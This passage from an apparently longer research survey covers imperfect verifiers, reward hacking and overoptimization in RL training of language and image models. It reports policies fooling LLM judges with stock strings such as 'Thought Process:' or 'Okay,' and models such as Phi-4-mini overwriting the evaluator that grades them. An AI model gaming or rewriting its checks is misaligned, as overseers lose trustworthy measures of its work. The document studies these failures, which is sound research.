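False negatives also occur without anyone planting them, and one remedy is to recheck rejected answers. Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a small language model, to do this and found that reducing false negatives improved training on mathematics. Cai and colleagues tested a version that uses less compute, in which a rule-based checker graded every answer and TinyV rechecked a random tenth of the rejections. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@8 on six mathematics benchmarks.

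| Policy | Before training | Rule-based checker | With rechecks | With rechecks and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 / 39.7 | 31.6 / 42.6 | 30.1 / 41.5 | 33.7 / 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 / 42.3 | 41.1 / 53.3 | 39.3 / 52.0 | 43.1 / 54.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 / 54.7 | 50.8 / 66.2 | 51.2 / 66.9 | 53.2 / 69.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 / 23.2 | 15.9 / 27.7 | 14.1 / 23.9 | 17.3 / 26.8 |

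Three of the four models did slightly worse when trained with rechecking alone than with the unrepaired checker. This is weak evidence against Xu and colleagues, because rechecking one rejection in ten fixes the checker only partly and adds new errors. If the checker rejects two identical correct answers, one may be rechecked and score 1 while the other keeps its 0. TinyV can also overturn a correct rejection.

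The forward correction, which used the rechecks to estimate the false negative rate, gave the best pass@1 for every model. But for two of the models, pass@8 was slightly lower than with the plain checker, so they became more reliable without being able to solve a wider range of problems.

All four policies did worse when a language model did all the grading than when the rule-based checker did. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 12.6% before training to 8.7% after. As in the arithmetic experiments, training worked better with a strict checker that wrongly rejects some answers than with a lenient judge.

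### Errors that change at every encounter

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reached the most reassuring conclusion, which is also their paper's title, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was mainly the share of tests a program passed. In the main experiment they reversed whole groups of results, as mentioned earlier, and chose the groups at random each time a problem came up.

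The clean runs ended with an average validation reward of 0.890. The average stayed within 1 point of that with up to 20% of groups reversed, was 2.0 points lower at 30%, and fell substantially at 40% and above. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 90 validation problems. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues say their results do not establish a general tolerance threshold.

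The arithmetic behind the tolerance is simple. Reversing a group turns its advantages $A$ into $-A$. If this happens with probability $p$, the average is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A,$$

so at 20% noise the policy still gets 60% of the signal, in the right direction. The next time the problem comes up, the verifier will probably grade the same wrong program correctly, so no wrong program earns a steady reward. Plesner and colleagues state that these experiments do not cover persistent blind spots.

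Replacing the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass brought the scoring errors closer to being persistent. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true reward peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 in clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the reward given by the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of what they should have accepted, but the smaller one also accepted more that it should have rejected. Each judge's results come from a single run.

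### Unit tests that leak

Real test suites have persistent errors that nobody planted. A wrong program that passes a weak set of tests passes it every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect in an experiment with preregistered main analyses. One set of runs used MBPP's original tests as the reward, about three per problem. The other used only the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per problem. Both sets otherwise used the same setup, with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, 250 training problems, 400 steps and five seeds.

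Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the model before training and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extra ones. This check takes little compute, and it predicted where the errors would occur in training with a rank correlation of 0.80. On problems that the check marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

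Because the extra tests have faults too, Zhang classified all 2,821 of the rewarded programs that failed them. About 48% were genuinely wrong, with an interval from 36% to 61%. Earlier versions of the classification gave 69% and then 60%, and the share fell as Zhang found more faults in the tests.

The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but did little measurable harm. On problems held out from training, the policy trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher than the one trained on the leaky tests, and the upper limit on the gap was 0.75, inside the preregistered margin of 1.5. Two other small models showed the same result. But both sets of runs gained only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP problems, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a quarter to a third of the gain. The result therefore rules out a large harm in absolute terms, but not a noticeable one relative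 to what the models learned.

The policy also did not learn to exploit the tests more as training went on. Programs that failed the extra tests made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, and the share did not grow in a run twice as long. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output. The policy did not settle on a single exploit either, and on the problem that contributed most, all 55 of the genuinely wrong programs were different. Zhang concludes that the tests rewarded errors the model already made and that the model did not learn new ones from them.

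The average may hide a loss on some problems. The policy trained on the original tests was 1.6 points behind on the 47 held-out problems that the check marked as leaky, and there was no difference on the other 81. Zhang treats this result as exploratory. Five problems account for 60% of the gap, and the gap did not clearly appear in the other two models.

### Why the papers disagree

Papers that found imperfect verifiers harmless mostly studied different errors from those that found them dangerous. Random errors cancel out over many samples. The policy can avoid systematic false negatives by changing the format of its answers, so accuracy recovers. Systematic false positives give the policy another way to earn the full reward, which may be easier than solving the problem.

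Overall error rates don't capture this difference. In the run with "reason step by", the verifier accepted every correct answer and at first no more than about 15% of wrong ones, so its initial J was at least about 0.85. The policy still ended with almost no correct answers. A verifier that rejected half of OLMo3's correct answers at random had a J of only 0.5, but the policy trained with it reached 80%.

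The leaky tests show that persistent false positives don't always lead to collapse. One likely reason is that a wrong program earns a reward on only one problem, whereas "python" earned a reward on every problem. A habit that is rewarded on every problem gets reinforcement from the whole training set and can spread through shared parameters. The models trained on leaky tests, which had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, found no such habit in a few hundred steps. Because this comparison crosses two tasks and several models, it suggests the explanation but doesn't prove it. An experiment could test this explanation by planting equal numbers of false positives on the same problems, tied to one shared feature in some runs and to unrelated features in others.

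Some models improve even when the reward carries little information. Plesner and colleagues cite a finding that Qwen models can learn from incorrect rewards in mathematics, and a later rebuttal that found noisy data does hurt. Improvement in a Qwen model trained with a noisy verifier is therefore weak evidence that the verifier is good enough, unless the model improves less with random rewards.

The papers also judge harm almost entirely by accuracy. By that standard, the verifier that drove Qwen3 out of English only delayed its training.

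## Reward hacking experiments in text and image models

In the arithmetic experiments with planted triggers, the researchers knew in advance which errors the policy might find. With a learned reward model or an LLM judge, a policy can also find errors unknown to its developers. In several published runs, a policy that found such an error gave the same worthless answer to nearly every prompt. Other unplanned errors did less damage, and whether they count as reward hacking depends on the definition.

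### Which scorers are hackable?

Researchers call the reward used in training the proxy, and what the designers really want the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Write $\tilde J(\pi)$ for the expected proxy reward of a policy π and $J(\pi)$ for its expected true reward. The proxy is then hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, with

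$$\tilde J(\pi') > \tilde J(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi') < J(\pi).$$

Almost every proxy meets this condition, even one that ranks all outputs correctly. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with true rewards of 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. The proxy gives them 1, 0.6 and 0. A policy that answers A 55% of the time and C 45% of the time averages 0.55 on both rewards. A policy that always answers B gets a proxy reward of 0.6 and a true reward of 0.5. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

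The example works because expected reward is a weighted average over outputs, and a randomized policy can mix outputs in any proportion. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all such policies are allowed, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically, as a reward and its double do. But if the only policies available are "always A", "always B" and "always C", the proxy in the example is unhackable.

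Language models do sample at random, so the condition fails for practically every scorer and doesn't tell a developer which ones are dangerous. In the example, the best policy under the proxy always answers A, which is also the best policy in truth. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore compare the result of optimization with a base policy. They first require the proxy to be reasonable, meaning that it correlates with the true reward on what the base policy does. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true reward than the base policy:

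$$J(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

One of their examples uses average traffic speed as a proxy for short commutes. The two are correlated under typical human driving, but a policy can score well on speed and still earn a lower true reward than human drivers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition for comparison and calls it less strict than Skalse's.

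The base policy is a weak baseline for this definition. The Qwen3 policy trained with the "Certainly" error wouldn't count as hacking because it performed far better than its base model, even though training with a perfect verifier worked much better. The definition also doesn't cover a loss of variety unless the true reward includes variety.

### Over-optimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as training moves a policy further from its starting point. Having people grade outputs at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the outputs with the gold model.

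For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple curve. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, and with two fitted constants $a$ and $b$,

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The score starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $\log d = a/b - 1$, and the score returns to zero at $\log d = a/b$. The distance $d$ is then $e$ times its value at the peak, so the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. Anyone who watches only the proxy score can miss the peak.

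Larger policies gained less from optimization because they started out better, but they over-optimized by about the same amount and peaked at about the same KL divergence. At a given divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy score a policy could reach but didn't measurably improve its gold score. The penalty could still help in this set-up by keeping the policy closer to its starting point.

Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning required more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same degree of optimization or over-optimization. A divergence that is excessive under best-of-n sampling can therefore be harmless under reinforcement learning.

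In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) extended the result to methods that train on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's comparisons in place of a gold score and found that the same formula fitted well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Overoptimization still occurred without the reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent it and may have made it worse.

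The effect of the amount of preference data is also unsettled. Gao and colleagues varied the amount but found no clear law. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the amount of data and the permitted KL divergence as separate budgets. It points out that earlier researchers usually took the proxy as given and did not examine how much divergence its training data could support.

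An average score can also hide hacking on particular prompts. Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, followed individual examples from one checkpoint to the next and checked whether the learned reward and the scores of two LLM judges moved in the same direction. Under aggressive training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, 14.45% of these transitions between checkpoints counted as localized reward hacking. Checkpoint averages missed such hacking in 3 of 12 settings. A version that penalized uncertain rewards had rates of about 11%, but the 95% interval for ordinary PPO runs from 10.16% to 18.75%, so the improvement may be due to chance.

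A rising gold score is good evidence only if the policy hasn't learned to exploit the gold scorer as well. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies trained against reasoning judges produced outputs that the gold judge also overrated. One of these policies reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark.

### A policy that answered "Thought Process:"

The clearest text example comes from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 general questions with an LLM judge as the scorer. The policy generated four answers to each question. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the policy's answer and the correct reference answer, and output YES for a reward of 1 or NO for a reward of 0. Training used REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO, with a KL coefficient of 0.01.

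During the run, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence rose sharply. The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3.00% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of the outputs as correct.

Zhao and colleagues don't report the true accuracy. According to their list of outputs, however, 99.24% were one of thirteen stock openings with no answer, so at most 0.76% could have been correct. The proxy reward therefore exceeded the true reward by at least 89 points.

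The KL penalty was far too weak to prevent this. If the original model gave "Thought Process:" as a complete answer once in a million samples, a model that always gives it would have a KL divergence from the original of log(1,000,000), or about 13.8. At a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty would be about 0.14, while the expected reward is about 0.9. This calculation leaves out the run's reward normalization, but it shows that even a very rare output can gain more in reward than it loses to the penalty.

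An audit would have revealed the problem, since the same judge accepted "Thought process:" as a complete answer to 67.0% of questions in a general test set and 90.9% of grade-school mathematics problems. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt and left only the answer and the reference, the judge's average acceptance of such empty phrases fell from 87.6% to zero on the grade-school problems. They suggest that large judges tend to solve the question themselves and compare their own solution, rather than the submitted answer, with the reference. Removing the question helped less on a set of open-ended questions, where the average fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and judges often need to see the question to grade such answers.

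Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict did not reliably reduce false positives. With reasoning and a majority vote over five verdicts, the average false positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter judge but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Zhao and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning. They added 20,000 solutions cut off after the first sentence, all labelled as wrong, to the judge's training data, which brought false positives on the stock phrases close to zero. They tested this judge on fixed outputs and did not repeat the reinforcement learning run with it.

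### Empty outputs in some runs but not others

The "Thought Process:" result comes from one collapsed run, so it can't show how often such a collapse happens. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) provides a better estimate by repeating the training with ten random seeds per condition. The experiments used GRPO and a Qwen3-30B judge that gives a yes-or-no verdict. The policy received no examples of outputs that fool the judge and had to find them by sampling.

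Five of the 10 runs on MATH, a set of competition problems, collapsed onto false positives, as did 3 of the 10 runs on the easier GSM8K. Gupta and Joshi report that 88% of the false positives were empty outputs and that the behavior became entrenched within about 170 steps.

The lock-in probably works like the plateau with "Certainly". Once the judge accepts every output in a group, the policy stops learning, and by then it no longer samples real attempts at the problems. Whether a run collapses may depend on how many empty outputs the policy samples before it gets good at the real task.

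Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the judge to reject such outputs and trained ten more policies on each dataset, none of which collapsed. True accuracy was 19.0% with the fine-tuned judge and 15.4% with the original one. The paper's rank-based test gives a p-value below 0.001 on both datasets, but the collapse counts alone are less conclusive. If 3 of 20 runs collapse for reasons unrelated to the judge, the chance that all three used the original judge is about 10%. For the five collapses on MATH, the chance is about 1.6%.

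The survey reports that hardening the judges cut the mean number of false positives during training, over ten seeds, from 655 to 42 and the median from 168 to 40. Before hardening, the mean was much higher than the median because some runs collapsed, so an average over seeds describes neither a typical failure nor a typical success. When Li and colleagues searched again for strings that fool the hardened judges, false positive rates still reached between 8.75% and 31%.

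### Better classification and worse training

Huang and colleagues found a case where the verifier that made fewer mistakes on a test set was the less safe reward. Their policy exploited this fine-tuned verifier after about 450 iterations by answering with a brace or gibberish, while the reward from xVerify stayed accurate.

Having a model recheck the answers that the rules reject limits false negatives, but it also means that nonsensical answers can be accepted after the rules have rejected them. Fine-tuning the verifier raised its precision on those rejected answers from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. However, it gave worse results than the original model when used as a reward to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The best checkpoint trained with the fine-tuned verifier averaged 55.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% with the original model as the verifier and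 55.0% with the rules alone.

The damage was greater in general science. After about 200 steps, the verifier's reward diverged from a reward based on GPT-4o's judgments, and the gap reached about 0.2. On the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, the policy scored 35.9%, slightly below its 36.4% before training. Training with the rule-based checker alone raised the score to 41.4%. If the benchmark score is treated as the true reward, this is reward hacking even by the lenient standard of Laidlaw and colleagues.

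In the run with xVerify, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 6.9% at step 50 to 21.7% at step 550. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the verifiers reach a verdict. The fine-tuned verifier is generative, so it writes out its reasoning before it decides, and a misleading answer can steer that reasoning. xVerify is discriminative and gives only a verdict.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it because xVerify also had twice as many parameters and different training data. The original generative model accepted 12.3% of fake answers on average, including 23.6% of those consisting of empty symbols, yet the policy never exploited this flaw during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover it. The survey reports a related experiment in which researchers built eight biases into LLM judges.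 Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never found the other two, which supports the idea that reward hacking depends on whether the policy discovers the flaw.

### Hacking in code and tool use

In coding tasks, a model may also be able to raise its score by writing a program that changes the tests that grade it. The survey describes an experiment by Wu and Tang in which the model Phi-4-mini could overwrite its evaluator. Its first attempts to hack failed, and it went back to ordinary solutions for a while before trying again and succeeding. By the end, it hacked in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. Khalifa and colleagues gave eight models access to a test harness, and only two learned to hack it through reinforcement learning. In a second experiment, they first trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six began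 to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed.

The survey's figures for the most capable models come from tests of finished models. Across 13 frontier models using tools on tasks graded by scripts, the share of attempts that exploited the grader ranged from 0% to 22.3%. In one set of tasks, closing loopholes in the graders reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the rate of real success. These tests don't measure how often models hack during production training. A developer may have trained the habit away before release, or a model may exploit a test environment more or less often than it did its training environments. Gupta and Joshi found no study that measures verifier errors while training agents on long tasks.

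### What image scorers reward

Image generation has no answer key, so a scorer may instead predict which picture people would prefer or check whether the requested objects appear. Neither method measures everything that makes a picture good. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the one-billion-parameter image generator Janus-Pro with several such scorers and tracked its performance on measures that were not part of the reward.

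The three scorers were HPS, which predicts human preferences, Grounding DINO, which detects objects, and a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether the picture matches the prompt. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps. With HPS as the reward, the HPS and aesthetic scores rose while measures of agreement with the prompt fell. The metrics in that run began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. With either of the other two scorers, agreement with the prompt improved while preference and aesthetic scores fell. Combining HPS with the object detector gave steadier but smaller gains.

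The changes in the images matched the scorers. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated colours, and training on the other two produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects. Wang and colleagues use the term "survivor features" for easily measured traits, such as high-contrast image artifacts, that remain when a scorer reduces many preferences to one number. Hong and colleagues also saw structural faults under every reward, including duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head.

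A drop on another automated metric doesn't prove that the pictures got worse, because that metric is imperfect too. The results on WISE, a separate benchmark, are more favourable to the trained models.

| Training reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics | Realism with a penalty for artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 | – |
| HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
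| Grounding DINO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

All four trained models beat the original on all three measures, so if WISE measures true quality, none of them counts as hacking by the base-policy definition. The last column, from runs with an added scorer that estimates the probability that a picture has no artifacts, shows that realism could still have improved a lot. In the HPS run, adding this scorer also lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55, so part of the earlier gain may have come from vivid but unrealistic pictures.

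Hong and colleagues tested the scorers on 202 pairs of pictures, one with artifacts and one without. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, which is no better than guessing. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs and scored the clean one higher in most of the rest. These two scorers seem to miss artifacts more than they reward them. If so, artifacts could spread because they accompany something the scorer rewards, or because training for the reward disrupts skills that the scorer doesn't measure. The test therefore doesn't fully support the paper's description of artifacts as an exploited loophole.

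### Why the highest score leaves few images

The expected score of a policy can't exceed the highest score that any single output gets:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) \;\le\; \max_y R(y).$$

The two sides are equal only if the policy puts all its probability on outputs with the top score. A verifier that returns 0 or 1 still allows a varied policy, as shown earlier. A neural scorer such as HPS returns a number with many decimal places, and it never gave both pictures the same score in any of the 202 pairs. Only a tiny set of images, perhaps one per prompt, can have the highest score, so maximizing the score without any penalty would remove all the others, however good they are.

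The object detector gave both images the same score in 71% of the pairs, so its set of top-scoring images should be much larger. Coarse scores allow more variety among top-scoring images, but also more artifacts, since an image with a bent racket can score as well as one with a straight racket.

A KL penalty weakens the preference for the higher-scoring output but doesn't reverse it. For the prompt "rubber sole shoes and a wooden chair", HPS scored a clean picture 0.3293 and a flawed one 0.3362. The gap is only 0.0069, but at a β of 0.001, the value in the earlier text examples, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the flawed picture over the clean one by $e^{6.9}$, or about 1,000.

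Real training runs stop long before this optimum, so the proof can't be used to estimate how much variety a given image model has lost. Hong and colleagues judged by eye that training with the object detector or the language model reduced diversity. They also mention an earlier method, DRaFT, whose developers reported that fine-tuned models sometimes lost diversity and settled into visual patterns specific to the reward.

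### What average pairwise distance misses

A common way to measure variety is to generate several images for the same prompt, turn each into a list of numbers $x_i$ with a neural network, and average the distances between all pairs:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert.$$

The measure is useful for detecting severe mode collapse, since identical images have a distance of zero. It is much less informative about particular classes of image. Suppose the prompt is "a cat", and the model produces photographs, paintings and pencil drawings. For simplicity, let two images in the same style have a distance of 0 and two in different styles a distance of 1. The expected value of $D$ is then one minus the sum of the squared shares of the three styles.

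| | Photographs | Paintings | Pencil drawings | Average pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 28% | 2% | 0.43 |
| Pencil drawings vanish | 71% | 29% | 0% | 0.41 |
| Pencil drawings vanish and paintings spread | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Photographs take over | 97% | 2% | 1% | 0.06 |

The complete loss of pencil drawings lowers the average by about 4%, which a developer could easily attribute to chance. If paintings also become more common, the measured diversity rises even though one of the three styles has disappeared.

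The pairwise distance $D$ can miss a change that affects all images alike, because it compares outputs with one another and not with the outputs from before training. If training adds the same vector $v$ to every $x_i$, the differences $x_i - x_j$ stay the same, and so does $D$. A model that has stopped making muted pictures and now makes only saturated ones could come close to this, although networks don't represent colour that neatly.

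Faults in images can raise the average distance between them. Two cats with differently misplaced legs may be further apart than two ordinary cats, just as wrong answers add to a count of distinct answers. Measuring the distance only among images that pass an independent quality check would remove this effect. Finding out whether a model still produces a particular style, such as pencil drawing, requires counting the images in that style.

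### Hacking with and without narrowing

The policy that answered "Thought Process:" lost nearly all its accuracy and nearly all its variety, but a policy can lose one without the other. In the run with the fine-tuned verifier, some exploits were single braces, but others were long strings of random characters. Two such strings are almost never the same, so this policy would appear highly diverse if measured by its number of distinct outputs.

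Programs that pass weak tests can also vary widely, as they did in Zhang's experiment with leaky unit tests. The survey describes a similar case in a logic benchmark where the policy was supposed to find a general rule. The checker tested only the predicted labels, so the policy listed the label of every example instead. These lists differ from problem to problem. The checker's score and the true score began to diverge at about step 250, and by step 500 the gap was 3.5 points on a ten-point scale.

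One likely reason for the difference is how much of an output it takes to trigger the scorer's error. If a fixed phrase is enough, the rest of the answer is unnecessary, and training reinforces the same few tokens on every prompt. If the error depends on the problem, as with a missing unit test, no single output works for all problems. Random characters are an intermediate case because writing them works on every prompt, but no particular string comes up often enough for training to favour it.

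Differences between the judges Li and colleagues tested could be used to check this explanation. Replacing the whole response with "Okay," (including the comma) turned 85% of the Qwen3-30B judge's rejections on MATH into acceptances. When the researchers instead added their strings to the end of a wrong solution, the Qwen and Gemma judges accepted at most 23% on average. A policy trained against such a judge therefore earns more reward by dropping the solution than by keeping it. Omni-Judge accepted 58.1% of wrong solutions with a string added, so a policy could keep writing varied solutions and still collect the reward. If the explanation is right, training against Omni-Judge should produce many different wrong answers with a common ending, while training against Qwen3-30B should produce short or empty ones. The empty outputs in the Qwen3-30B runs fit this prediction, and a matching set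 of runs with Omni-Judge would test whether its outputs stay varied.

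## Experiments that change the objective to keep more output types

If the training objective causes some of the narrowing, changing the objective should restore variety without lowering quality. Several research groups have tried this, but their results are an imperfect test of the explanation, because a strong push towards variety can offset narrowing whatever its cause.

### Higher rewards for rarer good answers

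GX-Chen and colleagues designed a method called MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation) around the formula for the KL-regularized optimum. It changes the reward of every output that scores at least a threshold τ. Among those outputs, the algorithm picks the one the reference model finds most probable, called the anchor $z$, and gives each good output $y$ the reward

$$\bar R(y) = R(z) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

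Outputs below the threshold keep their old reward. Putting the new reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\bar R(y)/\beta} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\,e^{R(z)/\beta},$$

which no longer depends on $y$, so all outputs above the threshold are equally probable at the optimum. If the reference model writes a fraction 90% of the time and a decimal 10%, the decimal gets a bonus of about 0.11 at a β of 0.05, and the optimum is half and half. The method also removes small score gaps, because every good output gets the anchor's score in place of its own.

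In the choice between 1 and 2, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed, but many MARA runs gave the two answers about equally often and followed the required format just as well. Changing the reward can therefore prevent this collapse. The experiment doesn't show whether the old optimum or the path of training caused it, because the bonus changes both.

The results on creative requests are weaker. MARA was built into RLOO, a relative of GRPO, so RLOO is the fairest baseline.

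| | Training reward | Reward from another model | Distinct kinds of answer | Difference in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The counts of distinct kinds have standard errors of about 0.25, so the gain with the reverse KL could easily be due to chance. The gain with the forward KL is about two standard errors. Neither version restored the difference in meaning between outputs, which training had reduced.

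GX-Chen and colleagues also trained models that write molecules as text. Training with MARA produced 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, a standard method, but the molecules did not cover more structural types. When all good outputs are equally likely, a type with more good outputs still gets a larger share of the probability.

### Dividing the reward by an outcome's frequency

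Sinha and colleagues target the winner-takes-all effect, in which training reinforces a common outcome more because the policy samples it more. Their method, IPS-GRPO (inverse probability scaling GRPO), divides each output's reward by the share of outputs in its group that have the same outcome. A floor on that share limits how large the scaled reward can get.

Suppose a group has eight correct answers, seven fractions and one decimal. Under ordinary GRPO, all eight score 1 and the policy learns nothing from them. With the scaling and no floor, each fraction scores 1/(7/8), or about 1.14, and the decimal scores 1/(1/8) = 8. After normalization, the decimal has an advantage of +2.65 and each fraction has −0.38, so the policy shifts towards decimals.

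In the model with one logit per class, the logits now follow

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = r_i - p_i\sum_k r_k,$$

which is zero when each outcome's probability equals its share of the total reward. If three formats have average rewards of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.60, they end at 38%, 38% and 24%.

The main test was HypoSpace, a set of puzzles, each with many valid solutions that a program can list. Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B and measured the percentage of all valid solutions that its samples recovered. FlowRL is an earlier method also designed to match probabilities to rewards.

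| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| 3D structures | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
| Boolean programs | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

These are large gains, averaged over five seeds. The setting is favourable, because a scorer with a complete list of solutions shouldn't reject a valid one. The result also depends on tuning. The 43.9% on causal graphs was the best of 15 combinations of group size and floor, and groups of four reached only 17.6%.

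The molecule results are harder to interpret. In 5,000 evaluations on one task, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 high-scoring molecules and REINVENT found one. But when GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT on a task of the same name, it found its first 100 in only about 1,430 evaluations. REINVENT seems to have failed in the IPS-GRPO paper for some other reason, which makes the improvement look larger than it probably is.

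IPS-GRPO preserves variety only among what the developer defines as outcomes. In a grid experiment with two equally good destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7, it kept both destinations but only a few paths to each. Likewise, on a mathematics problem where the outcome is the final answer, it would not preserve rare solution methods.

Making each answer's probability proportional to its reward also preserves mistakes. Suppose a scorer accepts the correct answer 95% of the time and each of 100 different wrong answers 2% of the time. If probabilities were exactly proportional to average reward, the correct answer would get a share of 0.95/2.95, or 32%. With ordinary training, its share would in theory approach 100%, because random scoring errors don't change the direction of learning when J is positive, meaning that the scorer accepts correct answers more often than wrong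 ones.

### Multiplying quality by difference in meaning

Developers often can't list the possible outcomes of an open-ended request. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, train a classifier to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Their method, Darling, multiplies each answer's quality reward by a diversity score, which is the share of the other answers in its group that differ from it in meaning. They multiply the two scores rather than add them because the scores have different scales, and one can dominate a sum.

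In one experiment, two Llama models were trained on 10,000 real user prompts with a reward model that scored quality. One of the baselines, DivPO, trains on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer is the most unusual of the good ones.

| | AlpacaEval win rate | Creative-writing Elo | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B before training | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
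| DivPO | 43.5% | 639 | 4.34 |
| Darling | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B before training | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| GRPO | 73.3% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| Darling | 80.4% | 1531 | 4.26 |

Darling's change to the reward removed the narrowing, and judges not used in training rated the answers higher. This is the best evidence among these experiments that the objective was partly responsible for the narrowing. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reward change, because Darling also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

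The count of distinct answers is less independent of the training reward than the quality scores are. It comes from the NoveltyBench benchmark, whose classifier was trained on the same human labels as Darling's, so Darling's training rewarded something very close to what the benchmark measures. A simpler measure, the share of distinct four-word sequences, also rose for the 8B model, from 92.8% with GRPO to 96.0% with Darling.

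One of the paper's examples shows a possible drawback. A user asks for one shop to try for a leather wallet and says they don't need the reasoning. The original 70B model answers "Amazon" all four times. The Darling model names Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each time with several lines of reasons. The suggestions are more varied, but the answers don't fully follow the request. Li, Zhang and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because their reasons differ.

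### Rehearsing the model's earlier answers

The three methods above change the reward. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, change the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Before training, the model answers each question eight times. If a Llama model gets at least six right, the question goes into a "near-perfect" set with a stored correct answer. On the other questions, the policy trains without any penalty. On the near-perfect set it minimizes the forward KL,

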